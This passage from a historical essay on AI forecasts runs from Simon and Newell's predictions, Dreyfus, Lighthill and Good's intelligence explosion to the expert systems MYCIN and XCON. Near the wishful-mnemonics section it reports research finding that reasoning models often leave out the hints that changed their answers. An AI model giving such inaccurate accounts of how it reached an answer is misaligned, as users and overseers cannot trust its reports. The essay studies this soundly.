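Newell and colleagues gave the program 52 theorems in the book's order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs, which helped it a lot. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had the earlier theorems, but took fifteen minutes when it had only the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed when it had only the axioms. Its success therefore depended partly on the good order in which Whitehead and Russell had put the theorems.

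Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, wasn't part of the evidence for the predictions. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it more than a year after the address. The program added means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference and applies an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation can't be applied yet, the program sets a new goal of changing the situation so that it can.

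Suppose the task is to turn "r and (not-p implies q)" into "(q or p) and r". The r is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two halves. The goal has "or" where the expression has "implies", so the program applies a rule that rewrites "not-p implies q" as "p or q". Finally, it swaps p and q.

The same procedure also solved puzzles, once a person had described them in terms of definite objects and operations. Drew McDermott, who criticized wishful mnemonics, later suggested that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a less misleading name.

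### From a few proofs to a world champion

Simon said he based the predictions on existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played fairly good checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs. But in another 1958 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs. Dreyfus quoted this remark against them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

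Simon and Newell reasoned, roughly, that because the Logic Theorist proved theorems by selective search, and people seem to solve problems the same way, a program for chess or management would need more of the same with different heuristics. But nobody had heuristics for strong chess, so the argument assumed know-how that they expected to acquire within the decade. It also stretched the evidence. Simon called a problem ill-structured if it was about words or symbols instead of numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practical method of calculation existed. Proving theorems in logic has an exact goal, so the Logic Theorist's success was not evidence that programs could handle the vague goals managers face all the time.

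The argument also assumed that the cost of searching would stay manageable. If a player has $b$ legal moves in each position, looking $n$ moves ahead means considering $b^n$ sequences. The MIT mathematician Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 7 as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess, which gives these totals:

| Moves ahead, counting both players | Checkers | Chess |
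|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 656 billion |

To look one more move ahead for each player, a chess program has to do 900 times the work. If computers double in speed every two years, they take about twenty years to become 900 times faster. Heuristics help by reducing $b$. A program that considers only five moves in each position has 15,625 sequences to check at a depth of six, but it may have discarded the winning move. Newell and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the Logic Theorist, whose running time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof.

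Other researchers objected at once. In a letter to the journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1958), also at RAND, offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions". In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn.

### How the predictions turned out

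No computer was close to winning the world chess title in November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, almost forty years after the address. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a forum post from October 1997, notes that the official title was not at stake. That hardly matters now, because ordinary chess programs have long been much stronger than any human champion.

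Deep Blue won by examining around 200 million positions a second, which is not how Simon had expected computers to win. According to Communications of the ACM, John McCarthy of the Dartmouth proposal was disappointed that Deep Blue had relied on computing power instead of an expert's understanding of the game. Selective search did better later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest conventional programs in 2017 while examining far fewer positions. But AlphaZero had learned which moves to examine by playing against itself, not from heuristics extracted from chess masters.

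The prediction about a theorem had also failed by 1967, on any ordinary reading of "important". Herbert Gelernter's program found an elegant proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had this proof in about AD 300, although the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had written that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. This counts only if "discover" means finding the proof, since Herbert Robbins had already posed the question.

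Machine mathematics has since advanced quickly. In July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which have known answers. By 2026 such models were proving results that nobody had proved before. Some of these proofs are written for Lean, a program that checks every step, so there is little doubt they are correct. Others still need to be checked by experts. Some of the results claimed in 2026 would be important by anyone's standard if they hold up, so the remaining argument is mostly about how much of the work people did.

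When Simon made the music prediction, he already had one favourable judge of the ILLIAC's music, so if one is enough, the prediction was close to true from the start. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer to calculate *ST/10*, and critics take his work seriously. But Xenakis wrote the program and edited its output, so most people would say that he composed the piece. If the computer has to be the composer and critics in general have to admire the result, the prediction had failed by 1967. Today's music generators can fool many listeners, but Simon's prediction was about whether critics would value the music.

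Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on how loosely one reads its second half. Few theories in psychology were programs in 1967, and most still aren't, particularly in social and clinical psychology. But Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology*, published that year, helped make it normal to describe the mind in terms of storing, retrieving and processing information. A generous reader could count such descriptions as qualitative statements about programs. In a letter quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon denied that calling the mind a computer was a metaphor and wrote that programs that simulate thought are psychological theories, with the same standing as the equations of physics.

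Simon never disowned the predictions. In a September 1998 email, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Simon 1998). The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that he said he had been wrong about chess by a factor of four. In the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a colleague recalls another defence, that such predictions were important for science because they galvanized the field.

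Simon put "within ten years" in every one of the predictions, and for an audience that planned things for a living, the deadline was a large part of the information. The predictions look good if you ignore it. They may well have galvanized the field, but defending them on that ground treats them as goals. A goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it on time, but it shouldn't be presented as an extrapolation from what programs can already do.

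### Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence"

Hubert Dreyfus compared the predictions with the state of the field two years before they fell due, in a paper published by RAND, where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist. He found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each seen an early success and then unexpected difficulty. A chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and Dreyfus found no improvement in it afterwards. He thought pattern recognition had stalled too, though it had no easy early successes. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert still disputed that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Machines were still not doing this by 1965.

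Dreyfus blamed the belief that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity", which encourages the first-step fallacy. He argued that people avoid the difficulties that stop computers because they process information in at least three ways that nobody could program:

- *Fringe consciousness.* A chess player notices that a rook is undefended before working out any moves. Dreyfus thought the player is vaguely aware of the whole board, and that this awareness draws attention to the important part without checking the pieces one by one.
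- *Telling the essential from the accidental.* People see which features of a problem matter. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs, they first sorted its twelve operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that they had supplied the insight before the program started.
- *Tolerance of ambiguity.* "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires, whereas Dreyfus thought a digital computer needs it to be completely definite.

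He thought that recognizing a face or a painter's style combines all three. On this basis, he divided intelligent activity into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | success |
| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | noughts and crosses, checkers, simple logic | success |
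| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities | chess, Go | a little success |
| Non-formal: depends on context that nobody has spelled out | riddles, real translation, recognizing distorted patterns | failure |

Dreyfus accepted that chess was possible for a computer in principle, since it could in theory work through every game. His argument about everyday life was stronger. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally another fact matters, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A computer can never finish checking every fact that might be relevant, but if it ignores some of them, it will sometimes miss the one that matters.

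He also accepted that the brain is a physical device that a digital computer could in principle simulate. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them would take far too long, so he concluded that non-formal activities would have to wait for a different kind of computer.

### Papert's reply and the game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game alongside Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

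Papert replied to Dreyfus in an MIT memo of January 1968 that is extremely rude but makes some good points. He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had confused: that digital computers have some limit in principle, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Only the third claim gave researchers a reason to stop, and Mac Hack had just gone well past the limit Dreyfus seemed to set.

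Papert replied to the racehorse argument that people overlook relevant facts too. A computer that sometimes misses what a clever person notices isn't superhuman, but it may still match ordinary human intelligence. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Chess has more possibilities than checkers, but this is a difference of degree, and Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s. Dreyfus had written that a program can explore "all possibilities" in checkers up to twenty moves deep. At seven choices a turn, that is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ sequences, which would take roughly 2,500 years at a million a second.

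Papert was less convincing about stagnation. He argued that a maturing science moves from building whole machines to studying technical problems, and that outsiders mistake this for a standstill. This can happen, but researchers in a stalled field could give the same explanation. He also wrote, only two months after the deadline for Simon's four predictions had passed, that Simon could more easily be accused of underestimating the field's achievements and prospects.

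### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. Chess programs played badly in 1965, and his protest about the sentence in the newsletter was fair. But his evidence was thin. Papert complained that he had relied mostly on early papers in a 1963 anthology. A few years without much improvement is also weak evidence of a dead end. Dreyfus had also stressed the lack of a machine that could read print. Papert wrote that several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968, and that the main obstacle had been cost.

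Both sides tended to assume that if the method they had in mind didn't work, nothing else would. Newell and colleagues thought that proving their theorems without heuristics would take centuries, but the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes using a better systematic method. Dreyfus reported this with some satisfaction, but then argued that chess programs could not succeed because every known heuristic either discarded good moves or left the search growing exponentially. Programmers eventually beat the world champion by finding safe ways to skip irrelevant positions and waiting for faster computers, although the search still grew exponentially.

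Dreyfus's claims about digital computers in general have fared worse. Digital computers now play chess and Go better than anyone. They also translate, recognize faces and cope with ambiguous sentences, which are kinds of task he expected them to fail at. These systems use networks of artificial neurons that are much simpler than a simulation of the brain's chemistry, so his objection that the equations for that chemistry were unknown and too slow to solve turned out not to matter.

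Such networks fit part of Dreyfus's diagnosis. Nobody gives them a list of the features that make up a face, and many weak cues affect the result without any of them being decisive. He had even written that the only way to get a computer to understand and translate language was to "program it to learn about the world". He dismissed this route because he thought that learning a language already required the human abilities he had described. It is hard to say whether trained networks have anything like fringe consciousness, but his forecast was about what digital computers could do, and it was wrong. Trained networks still sometimes miss the one odd fact that matters in a particular case, but most people at the races would also have missed the goldenrod.

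## Human-level machines "within a generation" and the Lighthill report

Simon and Newell had predicted four specific achievements, but in the 1960s other researchers forecast machines that could do everything people do with their minds. By 1972 Britain's main funder of university science had asked James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent view of the field.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

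The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the most ambitious of these forecasts in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He thought this would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", after which people would never need to invent anything again.

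He also gave a date. The website Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed forecasts, quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a forecaster who says "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time, so this is a milder failure than Simon and Newell's. It also doesn't count against the claim about an intelligence explosion, which concerned what would happen if the machine existed.

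Good acknowledged that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. He spent most of his paper trying to supply some of that understanding, with a theory of how the brain stores meanings and memories. He adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that neurons form groups, or "cell assemblies", that become active together. Good's date therefore depended on someone turning this theory, or a better one, into a working design within about 35 years. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, written after 1973, John McCarthy thought that filling the gaps in Hebb's ideas would take something much larger than the original work.

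Under this definition, a single intellectual activity at which some person still beats the machine is enough to show that it isn't ultraintelligent. Showing that a machine is ultraintelligent would require checking every intellectual activity, and Good didn't list them.

### From better thinker to better designer

Armstrong and colleagues recommend writing out the hidden assumptions in a forecast, because the real disagreement is often about them. Only part of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people designed the first such machine, and it is far better at design than any person, it should be able to design something at least as good as itself, but an explosion requires more than that.

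"Any man however clever" means one person at a time. Thousands of people would probably have contributed to the machine over several decades, and it could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. Running many copies might solve this problem, but only if copies are cheap, which isn't part of the definition. Designers also need factories and experiments. If it takes a year to build and test a new machine, a cleverer designer still has to wait for most of that year.

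The improvements must also not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and its successor scores 110. If every later gain is half the previous one, the scores go 115, 117.5, 118.75 and never reach 120. If every gain is instead 10% of the current score, they go 121, 133.1, 146.4 and grow without limit. Each machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the second case is an explosion. Both are consistent with Good's premises, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Which one to expect is partly a question of fact, and the section on task-length trends covers present evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research.

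### Minsky's generation

In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Boys Who Cried AI takes a generation to be thirty years and counts the forecast as a failure in 1997. Few people would dispute this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year, but no computer could hold an ordinary conversation or reliably say what was in a photograph.

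Minsky's book is about what machines can compute in theory, which is a good reason to think that AI is possible but doesn't show how long the programming will take. He also knew that much was missing. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that in the early 1960s he had tried to write a book on how intelligence works but "didn't know enough", so he wrote a long paper instead. He could still hope to find the missing ideas, but he needed a reason to expect them within thirty years. "Substantially solved" is also vague, because Minsky named no task that a machine would have to perform.

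In an undated remark in *Marvin Lee Minsky*, a biographical page, Minsky called it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". This is a good argument against treating human ability as a natural limit, but it has no bearing on how soon machines will get near it.

A more extreme forecast is also attributed to Minsky. In 1970, Life published Brad Darrach's article "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Pamela McCorduck reports in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, that Minsky insisted Darrach had misquoted him. It is fairer to judge Minsky by the 1967 forecast, which he published himself, though the article still shows what Life told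 its readers.

### What Michie's respondents expected

Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, had founded the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh. In 1972 he polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in Nature the following year. He asked them, among other things, how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Almost none chose ten years or less. The rest chose twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty, and more than fifty was the most common answer.

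Open Philanthropy calls Michie's poll by far the earliest expert survey on the subject. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts 63 respondents and notes that Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years. Minsky's "within a generation" falls in that gap, so the poll can't show exactly how many respondents agreed with him, though it does show that many expected human-level machines to take much longer.

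AI Impacts also finds that these researchers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, and were more pessimistic than the people who made six early public statements. Some of that difference is to be expected, because people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them. Famous quotations from the 1960s are therefore a poor guide to what the field believed. But the respondents had no test for "adult human level" either, so two people who answered "fifty years" may have had different machines in mind.

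### Lighthill's three categories

Some researchers were still making bold forecasts in 1972. "Able and respected scientists" wrote to James Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, was preparing a survey of AI for the Science Research Council. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and described the result as a highly personal view. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains this survey and comments by four other British scientists. Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

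| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | replacing people at particular tasks | reading print, recognizing speech, translation | some respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped |
| B: building robots, the "bridge" | imitating human abilities in a small artificial setting | stacking blocks, playing chess | very discouraging |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | understanding how brains and minds work | models of vision, memory and language | some respectable results, mainly for psychology |

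Automation and brain research had clear purposes, but Lighthill thought each had more in common with neighbouring fields than with the other. For example, whether a machine reads letters the way the brain does matters to a psychologist, but not to an engineer who just wants the machine to read them. So AI was a single field only if robot building supplied useful ideas to both automation and brain research, and Lighthill concluded that it didn't. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, with its useful parts joining engineering, psychology and neurobiology.

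Lighthill also wondered whether men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. This is the same growth that makes looking further ahead in chess so expensive, but Lighthill stressed what happens as a program's store of knowledge gets larger. Suppose a program solves a problem by applying facts one after another, and it can use any of its $n$ facts at each of $r$ steps. There are then $n^r$ possible sequences. If a solution takes five steps and the computer checks a million sequences a second, trying all of them takes this long:

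| Facts | Sequences of five | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 100 | 10 billion | under 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 trillion | about 32 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would finish the last row in less than twelve days, but adding a sixth step to the problem would bring the time back to 32 years. This is why Lighthill thought that faster computers would not be enough to save programs that relied on general search.

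Programs did better when people gave them heuristics based on knowledge of the problem. Lighthill saw this as a setback for AI, because the intelligence then came from the programmer. His example was chess, where the best programs played like experienced amateurs. He credited their success mainly to the people who had worked out how to score a position, and thought the computer contributed only speed and reliability.

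Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the field's most admired recent work. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in English, carry out instructions and ask about ambiguous ones. Some researchers had told Lighthill that it restored their optimism. He praised it warmly, but observed that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks. He argued that the program would need far more knowledge to handle a wider world, and that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose extending its methods. Dostert's 1954 demonstration had not answered his question of how the work required grows with the size of the problem.

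### The replies

Sutherland answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. Nobody could yet tell how well these would work with a large store of knowledge, so he thought Lighthill's pessimism on this point was almost "an act of faith". He also redefined the B in category B as basic research. Its purpose was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful in a factory or occurred in a brain.

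Michie made a similar point with an analogy. Aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, and wind tunnels are only equipment for studying it. He argued that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence, although he admitted that this theory was still "at a primitive stage". He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, even though the American effort in the field was at least twenty times Britain's. Some of them appeared in the survey's list of sources only because Lighthill had read their publications.

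McCarthy agreed that Lighthill had left out AI's own subject, the structure of problems and of the information needed to solve them. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". He also objected to Lighthill's use of automatic aircraft landing as an example of conventional engineering outdoing AI. Such systems used radio signals and a clear, straight runway, whereas a machine that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

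The critics were right that a subject can be worth studying without belonging to engineering or neurobiology, but that didn't show AI was making much progress. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly sided with Lighthill, could name one general principle that AI had found, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem, which gives conditions under which a search guided by estimates is certain to find the shortest route. He doubted there were many more to find. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, and thought funders should neither favour nor punish work because of the label.

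McCarthy also criticized researchers in his own field who get a computer to do something new and report that it worked without explaining how. He wrote that some inventors of general schemes, including the General Problem Solver, had believed that any knowledge or problem-solving skill would fit into their schemes, and that this belief led to published predictions with dates. In other words, the forecasters thought they already had the main idea and only needed to fill in the details.

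McCarthy had bet £250 of his own money that computers would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year. He had written that he would be disappointed but not very surprised to lose, and that he could not see how to set a deadline for solving the problem. That view was sensible, though it makes the bet look rash.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. He had been more careful in his written survey, where he reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect broad, self-organizing systems with a lot of knowledge in the twentieth century, and refused to speculate beyond 2000.

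Within those limits his forecasts were fairly accurate. No such system appeared by 2000, and researchers in vision, speech and robotics increasingly worked in separate communities. He was wrong that recognizing handwriting was "completely out of reach", since American banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the late 1990s. Those networks had learned from examples, and their design was partly based on models of the brain, so ideas from category C had helped to solve a problem in category A. Lighthill had expected connections of this kind to weaken.

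### British funding after the report

An overview accompanying the online text of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive, almost decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the Science Research Council. Research continued, notably at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982, with a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government's Alvey Programme for computing then took up the meeting's findings.

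Lighthill's share of the blame for the decline is less clear. The published survey contains no costed recommendations, and he had removed his specific comments on British projects. The Edinburgh department was already badly divided. The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that the council had steered Lighthill at the outset, in which case the report partly reflected doubts the council already had. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI, thought spending £1 million on it at once would be a mistake because Britain had too few first-class researchers. He put much of the British work about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, an assessment Michie rejected.

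Lighthill also predicted that work in category B would lose prestige and then funding. His report went to the body that awarded the funding and could have helped cause the cuts, so they are weak evidence that he was right about the science. As with ALPAC, a judgment about what to fund came to look like a judgment about what was possible.

### McDermott's renaming test

Three years later Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, criticized the field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), though he wrote that most AI researchers were responsible people and that other fields probably had equally bad faults. Ireson-Paine, in a work of the same title, summarizes the three mistakes McDermott ridiculed, all of which McDermott admitted making himself. One of them, a small-scale example of the know-how gap, is to behave as if finding the faults in the first version of a program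 were the same as having written the second.

McDermott complained that a programmer who uses names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL assumes what he ought to prove. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints, he warned that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives an example of McDermott's renaming test. A program stores the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which seems to record something about happiness. McDermott renamed STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, which made the statement look more dubious. Renaming HAPPINESS as G1074 leaves IS-A(G1074, G1073). If the program also stores IS-A(G1075, G1074), it can still infer that G1075 is a G1073. But it could make the same inference about oaks and trees, so nothing in the program is specifically about happiness. The name HAPPINESS would be more justified if G1074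 were connected to other things the program could do, such as recognizing a smile or predicting what would cheer somebody up.

The same question now comes up about language models. According to Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026), Mitchell has revived McDermott's phrase in writing about "reasoning" models, which produce a long intermediate text before they answer. Renaming that text G0034 does not affect the claim that models get more mathematics problems right when they produce it first, which anyone can check by comparing scores with and without it. But "the model showed its reasoning" becomes "the model produced G0034", and it is no longer obvious that the text records how the model reached its answer.

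Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its intermediate text only about a quarter of the time. The same year, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues ran an experiment even closer to McDermott's test. They trained small models to solve mazes, using examples whose intermediate steps came from different mazes. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct steps.

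The content of the intermediate steps probably matters more in large models that write in English than in small models that solve mazes. "Reasoning" is a fair name for the ability to solve problems that take several steps, since people can measure that, but the name is wishful when it leads a user to trust the intermediate text as an account of how the model got its answer.

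## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Lighthill had criticised AI because its programs did well mainly when people supplied them with knowledge of the problem. Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford made supplying that knowledge their method. They questioned human experts, wrote down what the experts knew as rules, and had a fairly simple program apply them. The programs became known as expert systems. Feigenbaum called the work "knowledge engineering", a phrase that, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, he modelled on Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering".

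Earlier forecasters had assumed know-how that nobody had. The knowledge engineers relied on know-how that doctors and engineers already had, so their forecasts depended on whether those experts could put it into words and on how the work would grow as the number of rules increased.

### How MYCIN used a rule

MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 three years later. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates Rule 37 into English. If nobody knows for certain what the organism is, the program checks whether it is:

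- gram-negative, meaning that it doesn't hold a standard violet stain
- rod-shaped
- aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen

If so, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism's family, it looked up the rules that could determine the family and tried to establish whether their conditions held, either by using other rules or by asking the doctor. A doctor who typed WHY in response to a question saw the rule that had prompted it.

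To calculate the certainty of a conclusion, the program multiplied the certainty of the rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the doctor was 0.5 certain that the organism was aerobic and sure of the other conditions, Rule 37 gave its conclusion a certainty of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, the program combined them as $x + y(1-x)$, so a second rule supporting the conclusion with a factor of 0.5 would raise its certainty from 0.4 to 0.7.

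To get these numbers, the team asked experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion $h$ once they knew that the evidence $e$ was true. If the answers had been probabilities, the factor would have been roughly

$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. But they weren't probabilities. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, looking back on the project in *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), admitted that their theoretical justification was flawed. The experts had mixed up how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. This did little harm in practice, because the program gave much the same advice whether a rule had 0.7 or 0.8.

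### The blinded evaluation of 1979

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from hospital records and summarized each as it stood before treatment. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed from these summaries. The eight people could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

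Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable here:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
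|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Yu and colleagues wrote that MYCIN was rated higher than any of the human prescribers. That is true in the first column, but in the second MYCIN tied with the treatment actually given. Only two ratings separated it from the best specialist. The eight ratings of each prescription were also not independent, and there were only ten cases. The result is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists in cases like these, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

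The program never left out a rare disease and checked the risk factors every time, which human intuition cannot ensure. But it depended on people more than the scores indicate, because a doctor had already examined each patient and decided what to record.

### Why hospitals didn't use it

The Stanford team planned to try MYCIN on the wards but never did, and it stopped work on the medical rules in 1978. Buchanan and Shortliffe give several reasons. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type that many answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter the important facts first, and they preferred to phone a specialist. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few kinds of infection. The team had believed that a good enough program would spread by itself, but later called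 this naive.

MYCIN also lacked knowledge that its builders had never thought to supply. John McCarthy once told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but no rule linking amniotic fluid to pregnancy.

Adding knowledge was slow. Buchanan and Shortliffe call knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". An engineer had to learn enough medicine to question the expert, choose a vocabulary, write the rules and run them on cases. The experts' first attempts were often too general, and they found it much easier to correct a rule after seeing it give bad advice about a particular patient. When experts disagreed, the team put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Tools that let experts enter rules without an engineer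 worked only for simple subjects. Some government agencies that funded this research seemed to believe that copying sentences out of textbooks would be enough.

### XCON's savings and its upkeep

The most famous commercial success was at Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer. Its customers chose from tens of thousands of parts, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and that the parts would work together. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the renaming test) began writing an expert system, later called XCON, to do this checking.

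According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON came to configure almost every computer Digital sold and saved the company $25 million a year. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, who worked on Digital's expert systems, put the net return at more than $40 million a year in 1989. Both figures are probably Digital's own estimates. Other firms followed. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) includes a chapter on savings and quality control at organizations such as IBM, Toyota and the British National Health Service.

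Rules work well for configuring computers because the parts either fit or they don't, so people can see when a rule is wrong, and because Digital's engineers had designed the parts themselves. Even so, the upkeep grew. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

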